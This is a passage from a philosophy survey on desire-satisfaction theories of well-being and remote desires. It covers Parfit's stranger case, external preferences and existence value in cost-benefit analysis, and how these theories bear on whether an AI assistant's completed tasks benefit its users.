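If a frustrated desire to know makes a real benefit seem like no benefit, this should happen whenever the person never finds out, and the benefit should be easy to see whenever they do. The table compares these predictions with the judgements that critics of the unrestricted theory usually make.

| Case | Does the person find out? | What the explanation predicts people will see | Usual judgement |
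|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's cure | No | Little or no benefit | No benefit |
| The number of atoms | No | Little or no benefit | No benefit |
| One's children flourishing after one's death | No | Little or no benefit | Often a benefit |
| An author's books being read | No | Little or no benefit | Often a benefit |
| Doing one's duty at great cost | Yes | A clear benefit | A loss on balance |

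The desire to know fits the two cases that led Yu to propose it but doesn't distinguish them from the parent's case or the author's. Yu could add other hidden desires. An author who has worked on a book for years probably also wants his life to be meaningful, a desire Yu attributes to Faith, and finding readers may satisfy it. The person who does their duty at great cost also wants to avoid injury. These additions would let the theory match all the judgements in the table, but adding a desire whenever a case requires one is fitting the theory to the cases.

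Yu provides a way to check such additions. Yu holds that someone desires something if they are disposed to act in ways they think will bring it about, or to feel attracted to the thought of it. We could therefore find out whether the author wants a meaningful life without asking whether his readers benefit him. But we would also need to know how strong each hidden desire is, and Yu's numbers are only illustrations.

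The explanation also has to cover people who know that their remote desires are satisfied. In Barrett's version of the story, he eventually hears of the recovery. Both desires are then satisfied, for a gain of 8, but Barrett still denies that this in itself makes him better off. Yu would have to explain this judgement in some other way.

To show that remote desires matter, Yu compares two versions of Parfit, neither of whom wants to know what happens to the stranger. One wants the stranger to recover and the other doesn't, and the stranger recovers in both cases. Yu finds it plausible that the Parfit who wants the stranger to recover has a slightly better life. But readers may prefer that life because this Parfit is more sympathetic. A better test would keep the desire the same and change only whether the stranger recovers. Forrester's comparison of the two duplicates works this way, and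 it counts against Yu's explanation.

Yu admits that the explanation fails when a remote desire is much stronger than the desire to know about it. Many people would give far more money to help future generations than to learn how those generations will live. If Tove's desire to know how the twenty-ninth century turns out has an intensity of 3, her frustrated curiosity reduces the benefit from 20 to 17. Few people who think she gains nothing could believe that she gains 17. Yu therefore does not claim to have solved the problem of remote desires.

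Neither Lukas nor Yu supports these claims about people's judgements with survey evidence, and they disagree about the effect of one detail. Lukas supposes that Parfit has no wish to learn about the cure, so that the cure will seem less relevant to his well-being. Yu thinks this detail makes it easier to believe that Parfit benefits.

A survey could test this by asking two groups whether the cure made Parfit's life better for him, and telling only one group that he had no wish to find out. If Yu is right, the group that was told should be more willing to say that he benefited. The survey would also have to distinguish a life that is good for Parfit from an admirable one, since respondents might confuse the two when judging his kindness.

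### Why some philosophers give up desire theories

Arneson used to defend a desire theory, and *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) traces how he changed his mind. In 1989 he identified welfare with the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would have after calm and thorough deliberation with full information. This definition required him to distinguish self-interested preferences from others, which he later found hard to do.

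In Arneson's example, someone sees a televised appeal for famine relief and forms a strong desire to help starving people far away. Satisfying this desire doesn't seem to improve that person's well-being. Arneson considers counting only desires about one's own life, but a desire to sacrifice one's life for others is also about one's own life.

He also considers letting people decide which of their desires bear on their welfare. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* reports his objection that this would make the theory viciously circular. To decide, a person would need some idea of her welfare that doesn't depend on satisfying her desires, but the theory says her welfare depends on nothing else. The objection works against theories that rely on the person's own verdict, but it is weaker against Barrett, who thinks it is simply a fact about a person's psychology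 for whose sake they want something.

Arneson had other reasons for leaving the desire theory. People who live under oppression may learn to want very little, and a theory based on desires may then imply that their lives go well. He had hoped to correct for this by asking what they would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. But oppression might damage someone so deeply that they would endorse their limited desires even then. Solving the problem of remote desires would not remove this difficulty, so it would not be enough to bring Arneson back to the theory.

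Darwall and Sumner also treat the range of our desires as a reason to base well-being on something other than desire. Darwall defines a person's good by what someone who cared about them should want for their sake, rather than by what the person wants. Sumner doubts that anything too remote to have a discernible effect on him can benefit him, and this doubt applies to the basic formula of the desire theory. He instead identifies well-being with authentic happiness, which must be informed and autonomous.

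All three share the idea that people's desires show what they care about, and that people care about much besides themselves. On this view, the case of the stranger is an ordinary example of how desires work, and we should expect any theory that equates a person's good with what they want to count too much as part of that good. Barrett can accept this about desires in general. He argues only that one restriction works, not that his theory is better than its rivals. If the restriction does work, the range of our desires gives us no reason to abandon the theory.

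### What hedonists say about the stranger

A hedonist has no difficulty with Parfit's original story. The cure never brings pleasure or spares pain for the person who wanted the stranger cured, so it does not benefit that person. On this view, the number of atoms makes no difference to anyone's well-being either, however much they care about it. Hedonism also explains why doing one's duty can be a great sacrifice, since a serious injury usually causes far more pain than a clear conscience can make up for.

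But hedonists have to say the same about hidden events that do seem to matter, such as the author's success with readers, the death of the exile's child and the deception of the businessman.

In 2006 Heathwood described a desire theory that has similar results. On this theory, people benefit when they want something and believe that they have it, whether or not they do. Lukas objects that the people who deceive the businessman would then not be harming him, so they would have no reason to feel guilty about doing so. Yu raises a different problem by imagining two businessmen who want love and respect but have no belief about whether they have them. The one who does have them seems better off than the one who doesn't, but on Heathwood's theory neither man gains anything from his desire.

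A hedonist could try to account for the businessman by giving less weight to pleasure that rests on a false belief. Suppose relief at a stranger's recovery is worth 10 if he has recovered and 5 if he hasn't. Two people receive letters saying that their strangers have recovered, and only one letter is true. The person with the true letter is better off by 5, although both feel exactly the same. A stranger's cure again affects the well-being of someone whose experiences it doesn't change, at least if that person believes the stranger was cured. Hedonists can avoid this result only by accepting that the two recipients are equally well off, and that the two businessmen are too.

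### Objective lists and distant achievements

An objective-list theory also implies that the cure does not benefit Parfit, as long as nothing on the list includes it. Wanting the stranger to recover does not make the recovery Parfit's own knowledge, friendship or achievement. In a passage that Arneson quotes, Parfit suggests combining such a list with desire, so that what is good for someone is to engage in activities such as love, rational activity and the awareness of beauty, while strongly wanting to do so. The cure does not benefit Parfit on this view either, because it is not one of his activities.

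Arneson denies that people must want or endorse something for it to be good for them. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* recounts his example of Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but thinks it worthless because she has accepted a silly theory of art. Arneson holds that the achievement is still good for her, although she would be better off if she also appreciated it. Ronald Dworkin, by contrast, describes a misanthrope who is deeply loved but sees no value in that love, and concludes that it does not make his life better.

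As a compromise, *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* proposes that something on the list benefits a person only if they would not rationally reject it after reflection. Samantha's poem would probably pass this test, since she would give up her theory of art after a little reflection. The compromise still excludes the stranger's cure, because a person's attitudes can remove goods from the list but not add any.

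The problem returns if the list includes the satisfaction of desires. Arneson thinks it reasonable to include the satisfaction of a person's important life aims, with each person deciding how important their aims are. If Tove's most important aim is that people flourish in the twenty-ninth century, a theorist who accepts this entry has to say whether their flourishing benefits her. According to *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, Arneson concedes that he still has to determine which desires count within this entry, but replies that the problem is smaller because a person's other goods do not depend on which desires count.

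Even if desires are left off the list, a person's well-being can still depend on distant events, because achievements can depend on them. Suppose Leonardo's drawings of flying machines had helped the Wright brothers build their aeroplane. If achievement is good for people, a list theorist has to decide whether a flight in 1903 completed an achievement of Leonardo's and so made his life better. List theorists therefore also face the question on which Portmore and von Kriegstein disagree, namely whether a person's own efforts must bring about the result.

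Knowledge raises a similar problem. Suppose two cosmologists in different universes have the same excellent evidence that the number of atoms in their own universe is prime. One universe contains an extra atom, so only one cosmologist is right and knows the answer. If knowledge is good in itself, that cosmologist is better off because of an atom that never affects either of them. A list theorist can say that knowing a trivial fact is worth very little, much as Lukas says of the stranger's cure. But anyone who finds even a tiny benefit absurd in Parfit's case needs to explain why it is acceptable here.

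## Preferences about other people and distant places in economics

Lukas can call the benefit of a stranger's cure negligible because he compares it with everything else one person wants. The comparison is less reassuring when someone adds up welfare across a population. If a million people each gain one point from a distant event, their combined gain could outweigh a terrible loss to the few people the event affects directly.

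*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) explains that economists who evaluate laws and public projects generally define a person's utility as the satisfaction of that person's preferences about states of the world, and treat social welfare as a function of everyone's utility. People have preferences about things far from their own lives, so this definition works much like the unrestricted desire theory.

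### One patient and ten well-wishers

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal from external preferences in his 1977 book *Taking Rights Seriously*. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, while an external preference is for other people to have or lack them. In Dworkin's example, a white applicant who favours a law school's exclusion of black students has a personal preference if his reason is that it improves his own chances, and an external one if his reason is that he despises black people. External preferences can also be kind, such as Parfit's hope for the stranger.

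Dworkin thought that utilitarians should count only personal preferences, because counting external ones is a form of double counting. Suppose Nadia is ill and wants a scarce drug, and her desire has an intensity of 10. Ten people who met her once on holiday also want her to have it, each with an intensity of 3, but none of them will ever hear what happened. If she gets the drug, the satisfied desires total 40 if the other people's desires count and 10 if they don't.

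The difference matters if another patient, Omar, needs the same dose. His desire for it has an intensity of 12, and he has no well-wishers. Whoever misses out has a frustrated desire, and if Nadia misses out, her well-wishers do too.

| Who gets the drug | Total with the well-wishers | Total without them |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 10 − 12 + 30 = +28 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Omar | 12 − 10 − 30 = −28 | 12 − 10 = +2 |

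Omar wants the drug more than Nadia does, but Nadia gets it because more people like her than like him. Dworkin objected that a person's chances should not depend in this way on other people's respect or affection.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences would be undercounting. The ten well-wishers are separate people, and each of their desires enters the sum once. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" begs the question, since it fits only if we have already decided on other grounds that external preferences should not count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument.

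A theory of well-being could supply those other grounds, because whether the sum contains a mistake depends on whether remote desires count toward well-being. If Nadia's treatment makes each well-wisher's life go better, the extra 30 points represent benefits to ten people, and leaving them out ignores those people. If the treatment benefits only Nadia, including the points exaggerates what the drug achieves.

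The economist John Harsanyi, who defended preference utilitarianism, at first excluded only moral preferences. He kept altruistic ones, noting that most people give more weight to their family and friends than to strangers. He later excluded all external preferences, including benevolent ones, arguing that utilitarians should give everyone's interests equal weight, however many friends a person has.

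Harsanyi's reason may justify a rule for dividing up scarce goods without showing that Nadia's well-wishers gain nothing from the satisfaction of their desires. Suppose they are close friends who would hear of her death and grieve, and that grief would lower each friend's well-being by 1 point. Even if we ignore their hopes for her, treating Omar now has a value of 2 − 10 = −8, compared with −2 for treating Nadia. Nadia again gets the drug because more people love her. If this is unfair to Omar, the hospital has a reason to ignore some real benefits and harms when it chooses between patients, since grief is bad for people on almost any theory.

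### Hostile and political preferences

Hostile preferences make the fairness problem worse. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced against a small minority that merely knowing it is there disturbs them. Suppose that driving a family of five out of a town would take 100 points from each member and give 1 point to each intolerant neighbour. With 501 such neighbours, expulsion would raise the total by 1 point.

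R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by arguing that real cases will not have such numbers, and that ordinary moral intuitions are unreliable in fantastic ones. Chang answers that the calculation can favour persecution even if no one's hatred is extraordinarily intense, because a larger majority has the same effect. He therefore thinks we should exclude hostile preferences altogether instead of giving them less weight. If they counted for a tenth as much, the expulsion would need the support of 5,001 neighbours, but some number would still be enough.

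Counting only desires that affect well-being would exclude the hostility of people who never meet the family or hear about it, but not the discomfort of Williams's majority. That discomfort is bad for them on any theory that counts unpleasant feelings, so a utilitarian needs a moral reason to ignore it.

Dworkin gave a reason to exclude some political preferences. A Nazi wants Jews to have less of what they want because they are Jews. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences have equal weight, so Dworkin argued that they cannot treat the Nazi's preference as neutrally as a taste for one food over another. Chang replies that counting it would not strictly contradict utilitarianism, because someone can think a political theory is false and still count the preferences of people who believe it. He adds that Dworkin's argument would also exclude preferences based on attractive theories of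 justice that conflict with utilitarianism.

### Sympathy and commitment

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen distinguished two kinds of concern for others, sympathy and commitment. Someone who feels sick at knowing that others are being tortured has sympathy. Someone who does not feel worse for knowing it, but thinks it wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, has commitment. Acting from commitment can mean knowingly choosing something worse for yourself.

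Sen considered actions based on sympathy egoistic in one sense, because people who feel others' pain can relieve their own by helping. In *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, Peacock (2019) distinguishes contemplative sympathy from active sympathy, which leads people to act, and argues that the contemplative kind is more basic. He also finds that altruism can involve either sympathy or commitment, so we cannot tell which of the two moved someone just by knowing that they were altruistic.

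Suppose Anna and Bruno each give $100 to a campaign to free political prisoners. Anna lies awake thinking about the prisoners, while Bruno sleeps well but believes their imprisonment is unjust. When both learn that the prisoners have been freed, Anna's distress ends, while Bruno thinks justice has been done but feels no different.

Most restrictions on desires still count Anna's desire to be rid of the distress that her sympathy causes. That desire is about her own life, meets the self-involvement condition, and is for her own sake. Her desire that the prisoners go free is different, and she may have it entirely for their sake. A convincing false report of their release would satisfy only the first desire. A restriction that counts only the first therefore includes the effect of sympathy on Anna, but doesn't count the prisoners' freedom itself as a benefit to her.

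The restricted theories disagree about commitment. On Barrett's theory, the prisoners' release does not benefit Bruno, since he wants it for their sake or for the sake of justice. Heathwood's theory gives the same result if Bruno feels no enthusiasm for the cause. On von Kriegstein's theory, however, Bruno has a stake in the result because he acted to bring it about. If Bruno also wants to do his duty, the Success Theory counts the satisfaction of that desire toward his well-being. Not every restricted desire theory will therefore suit an economist who wants to include sympathy and exclude commitment.

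### Places that people will never visit

People also care about places. Existence value is the value people put on something in nature apart from any use that they or others make of it. Economists usually measure it by the most that people would pay to protect the thing. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann trace the idea to work by John Krutilla in 1967. Economists also use the terms non-use value and passive use value, which can include concerns such as leaving a place intact for later generations.

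Economists can learn something about how much people value using a coast from their fishing trips and hotel bookings, but someone who is merely glad that the coast exists leaves no such evidence. Economists therefore use contingent valuation, a survey in which they describe a way of protecting something and ask people whether they would pay a certain amount for it.

The best-known survey came after the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues designed the survey for the State of Alaska and report it in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003). Interviewers visited people at home across the United States and used maps and photographs to explain the damage. They told respondents that the oil had killed an estimated 75,000 to 150,000 birds but threatened no Alaskan bird species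 with extinction.

The interviewers then described a ten-year programme in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound and prevent a similar spill. Respondents said whether they would vote for it if it cost their household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, depending on the version of the questionnaire. A follow-up question used a higher amount for those who had voted yes and a lower one for everyone else. The interviewers also mentioned reasons for voting no, such as having more important uses for the money.

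Twenty-one years after that spill, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets* (2017) reports a similar survey, in which respondents voted on a programme to prevent another such spill. One group read about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. A second group read about these and about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

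| | Exxon Valdez | Deepwater Horizon, longer list of harms |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 1,043 | 3,656 for both lists together |
| Response rate | 75% | 48% for both lists together |
| Votes in favour at the lowest tax | 67% at $10 | 58% at $15 |
| Votes in favour at the highest tax | 34% at $120 | 28% at $435 |
| Estimate per household | Median of $30 | Mean of at least $153 |
| National estimate | $2.8 billion | $17.2 billion |

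The national figures are hard to compare because one uses a median and the other a mean. A few people who would pay a great deal raise the mean but hardly affect the median. Carson and colleagues put the Exxon Valdez total at $4.87 billion, using the most cautious estimate of the mean.

In both surveys, support fell as the tax rose, as it should if people were considering the cost. In the later survey, the estimate was $136 per household for the shorter list of harms and $153 for the longer one, which added dolphins, corals and turtles. Respondents therefore noticed the extra harm, although it raised the estimate by only about an eighth.

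Both totals include more than existence value. The Deepwater Horizon estimate covers use as well as non-use. In the Exxon Valdez survey, about a third of respondents thought their household was at least somewhat likely to visit Alaska, and there was weak evidence that these respondents would pay more. Still, Alaska's coast seems to have mattered mostly to people who were not using it. Carson (2012) compares about $3 billion in lost passive use with about $4 million in lost recreation.

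### Whether the payments measure welfare

Suppose Ruth lives in Ohio and would pay at most $60 for the escort ships. She votes for them, pays a tax of $30 and never thinks about Alaska again. The ships prevent a spill that she would never have heard about. On the standard economic view, she is better off by the equivalent of $30, because she would have paid up to $30 more for the same result. On most restricted desire theories, the ships do nothing for her well-being, so she is worse off by whatever benefit she would have got from the $30.

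Sen complained that desire theories make people egoists by definition, and Hart and Latacz-Lohmann apply this complaint to existence value. Economists recognize that people may value nature for reasons unrelated to using it, yet they include all these valuations when they calculate welfare. Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson, who worked on the Exxon Valdez survey, defended the practice by arguing that ethical choices also serve the person who makes them. Overvold's argument about self-sacrifice challenges this defence, since it seems possible to pay for something knowing that it will leave you worse off.

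Paul Milgrom argued in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993) that cost-benefit analysts should leave out what people would pay from altruism or a sense of duty, and should count existence values only if they reflect people's own economic interests. An analysis that includes payments made out of concern for others can count the same benefit twice.

An example shows how this could make a bad project look good. Two neighbours are considering a shared garden that would cost them $50 each. Each would get $45 worth of enjoyment from it, so each would lose $5 on balance. Each also cares about the other's welfare half as much as his own. In a survey that includes the other's enjoyment, each would value the garden at $45 + $22.50 = $67.50. The total of $135 exceeds the $100 cost. But someone who cares about his neighbour's welfare should also care that the neighbour has to pay. With both costs included,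 each values the project at −$5 − $2.50 = −$7.50, so both should reject it.

The result changes if the neighbours care only about each other's enjoyment of the garden, and not about each other's money. Each then values the project at a net $67.50 − $50 = $17.50, so both want it. Leaving out their concern for each other would block it. So the argument against counting altruism is strongest when people care about others' welfare as a whole, including what those others have to pay.

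Milgrom's double-counting objection is weaker for wildlife. Seabirds pay no tax, and a calculation that includes only human welfare doesn't otherwise count their survival. Including the vote of someone who supports the escort ships for the birds' sake therefore doesn't count the same benefit twice. Milgrom's opponents can accept his point about altruism between people and still want to count what people would pay to save the birds. But they would need to show that saving the birds makes those people better off.

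### Leaving out disinterested preferences

Matthew Adler and Eric Posner think government agencies should use cost-benefit analysis to promote overall welfare, but should not assume that every preference is a good guide to it. In *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1999), they defend the method as reasonable when preferences are undistorted or when analysts can reconstruct what undistorted preferences would be. In *Implementing Cost-Benefit Analysis*, they call a preference distorted if satisfying it does not improve the person's well-being. Distorted preferences include those that are disinterested, based on poor information, or adapted to bad circumstances.

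*Regulatory tool*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of their later book, illustrates the proposal with Alaska. If someone who is unlikely ever to visit the Alaskan coast wants it unspoiled, an agency might give that wish less weight than a resident's wish for a job in the oil industry. The review adds that an environmentalist might take the opposite view.

To follow this proposal, agencies would need a way to identify disinterested preferences, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The surveys make this harder in practice because they produce a single figure for people with mixed motives. Ruth might want to visit Alaska one day, dislike seeing oiled birds on television and believe that polluting the Sound is wrong. Her vote doesn't show how much of her $60 reflects each reason.

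Posner later defended a more inclusive approach. In *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, Posner and Sunstein (2017) argue that people lose welfare when a policy compromises moral values they care about. They think that agencies are wrong to ignore these values, and that the best way to measure the loss is to find out what people would pay to avoid it.

If people feel distress at such a policy, even a hedonist can agree that it harms them. But people may be willing to pay much more than avoiding the distress is worth to them. Bruno, for example, would pay to free prisoners without feeling any distress. To estimate the difference, a survey could ask one group what they would pay for the escort ships and another what they would pay if they would never learn whether a spill had happened. If the second group offered nearly as much, most of the money would not be for their own peace of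 mind.

Another problem with excluding disinterested preferences is that it can violate the Pareto principle, on which one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. Suppose every household in a country would gladly pay a $30 tax to protect a remote coast for its birds. An agency that ignored this preference would count only the tax and reject the programme, although every household wanted it. Chang, who adopts a modified version of Dworkin's distinction, proposes giving the Pareto principle priority, so that fairness matters only when people's preferences conflict. Preferences did conflict in the oil-spill surveys, so his proposal alone would not require an agency to count the votes for the birds.

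Sobel suggests separating what is good for people from what should count in public decisions. Someone may prefer saving 10,000 acres of rain forest to an important boost to her career, without thinking the forest would do more for her well-being. If we count only her well-being, we ignore much of what matters to her. Sobel would let each person, when well informed, decide which of her concerns get the weight she is due. We could then count Ruth's vote in full without claiming the ships benefit her.

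Under Sobel's proposal, Nadia's well-wishers could also choose to support her claim to the drug, and Omar could still lose because he has no friends. Supporting her would leave the well-wishers with less weight for their own concerns. But the total would no longer measure how well people's lives go, so an agency could not present it as a measure of welfare.

### Official guidance

The main US guidance for analysing federal regulations is Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2003. The office replaced it with a revised version in November 2023, then reinstated the 2003 version in February 2025 (*Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, 2025).

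The 2003 circular recognizes non-use values, including existence value, and allows agencies to estimate them with surveys. It treats altruism much as the garden example suggests. General concern for other people's welfare should add to both benefits and costs, so agencies need not measure it. But they should consider evidence that people care selectively about some effects on others. The circular does not adopt Adler and Posner's broader proposal to leave out disinterested preferences.

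American law on environmental damage also allows for these values. In 1989 a federal court held that the public could recover losses of passive use under two major pollution statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* notes that the damage rules of the Superfund hazardous-waste programme explicitly recognize contingent valuation, a survey method. After critics attacked the method, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration appointed a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel concluded that such surveys can provide useful information about passive use if they meet strict guidelines.

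Someone who thinks that Ruth loses no well-being when a distant coast is polluted can still accept much of this law. Carson and colleagues explain that the government must spend the money it recovers on restoring the damaged resources or acquiring similar ones, so Ruth is not compensated for a loss she may never have suffered. That person would find it harder to accept using the surveys to set the amount, because the damages are supposed to match what the public lost.

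## An AI assistant's success and the user's well-being

Ruth's vote for the escort ships shows that she wants the Alaskan coast protected, but not that its protection makes her better off. The same question arises when an AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, drafts a document, exchanges emails with other people or carries out a multi-step task for a user. If the assistant succeeds, the user gets what they asked for, but whether their life goes better as a result depends on which satisfied desires count toward well-being.

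### Five requests

Suppose Marta asks an assistant for help with five things:

- Her landlord won't repair the heating, although she has written to him four times. She wants the assistant to settle the dispute so that she can live comfortably in her flat.
- She has spent six years on a novel and wants the assistant to write the last 80 pages.
- She wants it to plan her son's schooling so that he gets a good education.
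- She has read about a stranger who needs surgery to walk again, and she wants it to run an online appeal for the money.
- She wants it to draft a submission to a foreign parliament, supporting a law to protect domestic workers. She will never learn what happens to the law.

Completing one of these tasks does not always satisfy the desire behind it. Marta wants the submission only as a means to getting the law passed, and desire theorists usually count only intrinsic desires. On this view, if the parliament rejects the law, even an excellent draft does not add to her well-being.

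If the law passes, the assistant has benefited her only if the draft made a difference. Suppose she wants the law with an intensity of 6, and the submission raises its chance of passing from 40 to 41 per cent. On the unrestricted theory, she is 12 points better off if the law passes than if it fails, so the submission raises her expected well-being by 0.12 points.

The table assumes that the assistant's work brings about everything Marta wants. It covers only the benefit of satisfying the desire, not her pleasure at good news or any later effects on her life. These cases are new, and the verdicts are inferences from each theory, not claims that its defenders have made about AI.

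| Request | Unrestricted | Own life | Self-involvement | Aims | Own sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the dispute with the landlord | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finish the novel | Yes | Probably | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plan her son's schooling | Yes | In part | No | Yes | In part |
| Raise money for the stranger's surgery | Yes | No | No | A little | No |
| Draft the submission on the foreign law | Yes | No | No | A little | No |

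The views agree about the heating because living comfortably is part of Marta's own life and requires her to be alive, she has been trying to bring it about, and she wants it for her own sake.

They disagree about the novel because other people can finish a book after its author dies, as Brandon Sanderson did with Robert Jordan's fantasy series *The Wheel of Time*. Marta's desire that the novel be finished therefore fails Overvold's self-involvement condition. Her desire to finish it herself would pass, since she can do that only while she exists, but the assistant frustrates that desire by writing the ending. If a separate desire to have the book finished within her lifetime counted, the stranger's surgery would count too.

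On the Success Theory, Marta benefits only from being a successful parent, like Parfit's exile. If she chose the assistant's plan carefully and saw it through, her son's education is partly her success. On Barrett's theory, she benefits to the extent that she wants her son to be well educated for her own sake as well as his.

Marta has never met the stranger or the domestic workers, and most of the restrictions exclude her desires for them. The aims column differs because it follows von Kriegstein's scale of commitment, and Marta did something for the stranger by asking for the appeal. That was very little, so on this view the surgery benefits Marta only a little.

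Before assistants existed, Marta might have had to give up several weekends for the stranger's surgery to become one of her aims. Now she can start pursuing almost any distant wish by typing a sentence. If even a small commitment counts, the odd consequence is that far fewer of a user's wishes are idle, and more distant events slightly affect the user's well-being. The number of atoms is still irrelevant, because asking an assistant to change it does nothing to bring the change about.

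The disagreements in the table would also affect any measure of how much an assistant benefits its users. Suppose a developer records 1,000 successes, 200 with each kind of request. On the unrestricted theory, all 1,000 benefit the users who made the requests. On the self-involvement view, only the 200 successes in landlord disputes do. On Barrett's theory, 400 successes count in full and another 200 in part.

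### What the wording leaves out

In the table, Marta has the motives that people usually have, but an assistant cannot tell this from her words. Suppose two tenants each ask an assistant to get the heating repaired. One wants to be warm this winter. The other is moving out next week and wants the repair for the family moving in. Both want the heating to work, and they may type the same request. On Barrett's theory, the repair benefits only the tenant who is staying.

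Dorsey's example of the two vaccinators raised the same difficulty for theories that consider only the object of a desire. An assistant has even less information, because a request may not reveal the object either. "Finish my novel" could express a wish for the book to exist, for readers to enjoy it, or for Marta to become a published novelist.

An assistant would need different information on each view to judge whether success would benefit a user. Suppose a father asks for a plan to get his daughter into a music conservatory.

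| View | What the assistant would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Whether he wants her admission as an end in itself, and how strongly |
| Own life | Whether he wants her to succeed or wants to be the parent of a successful musician |
| Self-involvement | Whether what he wants could come about after his death |
| Aims | What he has done, or resolved to do, to bring it about |
| Own sake | For whose sake he wants it |

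Asking him for whose sake he wants it may not help, because he may not know, and few fathers would admit to wanting it for themselves. The answer may also be a matter of degree, since he can want it partly for his own sake and partly for hers, like the partners in Barrett's joint project.

The assistant could learn more about the father's motive by asking what he would want if his daughter decided she would rather be a carpenter. A father who wants the conservatory for her sake has a reason to reconsider, while one who wants to make up for his own failed audition may not. His answer would be evidence of his motive but wouldn't settle it. He might insist on the conservatory for her sake because he believes she would regret giving up music, or abandon a plan he wanted for his own sake because he also loves her.

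Some questions that seem helpful don't show for whose sake a person wants something. If the father says he would want his daughter to succeed even if he never heard about it, we learn only that he wants more than good news. A person can want something for his or her own benefit without expecting to find out about it, as the deceived businessman wanted his family's love.

In most conversations, an assistant doesn't need to find out whether a father wants his daughter's success partly for his own sake or only for hers. He needs the same list of conservatories and the same audition dates either way. His motive becomes relevant when the plan would require a large sacrifice from him, such as using up his pension. On Barrett's theory, his daughter's success makes up for some of that sacrifice if he wants it partly for his own sake. The success itself doesn't benefit him if he wants it only for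 hers, although he may still think the sacrifice well worth making.

### When the assistant does the work

An assistant may fully accomplish a user's goal and still leave the user with less of an achievement. Portmore's Achievement View requires some effort from the user, and Keller measures an achievement by that effort.

Marta loses little by delegating the dispute with her landlord, because she wanted a warm flat, not a victory. The novel is different. She wrote 270 pages before the assistant wrote 80, so she contributed a great deal to the finished book. If we give her one point for every 100 hours of productive effort, her 3,000 hours are worth 30 points. Finishing the book herself would have taken another 500 hours and brought the total to 35, so she gives up 5 points of achievement by delegating the ending.

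She also gets 500 hours back. If she spends them on something worth more than 5 points to her, such as a second book or more time with her son, she is better off on balance. Valuing effort therefore doesn't imply that people should refuse help. But on Keller's measure, making a task easier always involves some loss of well-being, even if nobody wants the task to be hard. Portmore's objection about extra trips to the library applies here too, since a writer who has to format her own footnotes doesn't seem to benefit from the formatting.

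Portmore would look instead at what Marta gave up for the novel. Suppose she turned down a promotion to write in the evenings. Whether the finished book makes that sacrifice worthwhile depends on why she turned the promotion down. A book with 80 pages by an assistant may be enough if she wanted to tell readers her grandmother's story, but it may not be if she wanted to prove that she could write a novel.

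Page counts and hours are rough measures of a person's contribution. An architect can take credit for a building without laying a brick. If Marta decides how the story ends, rejects eleven drafts and rewrites the dialogue, the last 80 pages reflect much of her judgement. They reflect almost none of it if she sends the first draft to a publisher unread. She has delegated the ending in both cases, but only in the second is it hard to see the ending as her achievement.

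Von Kriegstein, by contrast, holds that a result benefits a person who is committed to it, no matter who brings it about. He uses this point to distinguish his view from theories on which achievement is good for people regardless of their attitudes. Some theorists also recognize accidental achievements, which the achiever never aimed at. On von Kriegstein's view, these would not add to a person's well-being as satisfied commitments.

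His account of commitment suits delegation well because it includes a resolve to invest effort "should the need arise". Suppose two users each ask an assistant to raise money for a stranger's surgery, and the appeal reaches its target within an hour. The first user had decided to spend her weekends fundraising if the appeal failed. The second would have done nothing more. On his account, the first user was more committed, even though both only typed a request.

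| How the money was raised | Benefit on views that value the user's own effort | Benefit on von Kriegstein's view |
|---|---|---|
| The user spent her weekends raising it | Large | Large |
| The assistant raised it, but the user had resolved to do so if necessary | Small | Large |
| The assistant raised it for a user who would otherwise have given up | Small | Small |

An assistant could not distinguish the two delegating users by their behaviour. Von Kriegstein distinguishes a resolve from a mere disposition to act in the right circumstances, but adds that the difference is psychological and need not show in behaviour. The users would have behaved differently from each other if the appeal had failed, but it succeeded quickly, so the assistant lacks the best evidence of how much the result meant to each of them.

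Von Kriegstein's verdict is more plausible for the surgery. If the first user wanted the stranger to walk, it would be strange to tell her that the appeal had benefited her less because it was so efficient. The opposite verdict seems right for the novel, because having a novel written for you is a poor substitute for writing one.

Von Kriegstein can accept both judgements if the two people are committed to different kinds of things. The fundraiser is committed to the stranger's recovery, which can happen whoever raises the money. Marta may be committed to writing a novel herself, which doesn't happen if the assistant writes it. The assistant should therefore ask whether she wants to write the ending herself or just wants the book finished. If she wants to write it, the assistant could help more by commenting on her drafts.

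### Other reasons to help

A successful appeal for the stranger's surgery would allow someone to walk again, which is a good reason for an assistant to help even if, as most restricted theories imply, it would do little for Marta's own well-being. The submission might protect domestic workers, and Marta is entitled to express political opinions even if nothing comes of them. Her son stands to gain the most from the schooling request.

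A benefit to the user also doesn't always justify helping. Suppose the assistant could get Marta's heating repaired by forging a surveyor's report. A warm flat would benefit her on all five views, but the forgery would still be wrong. Or suppose a user, purely out of spite, wants a rival's bakery to fail. On the unrestricted theory, its failure would be good for the user. The assistant can refuse to help without first proving that theory false.

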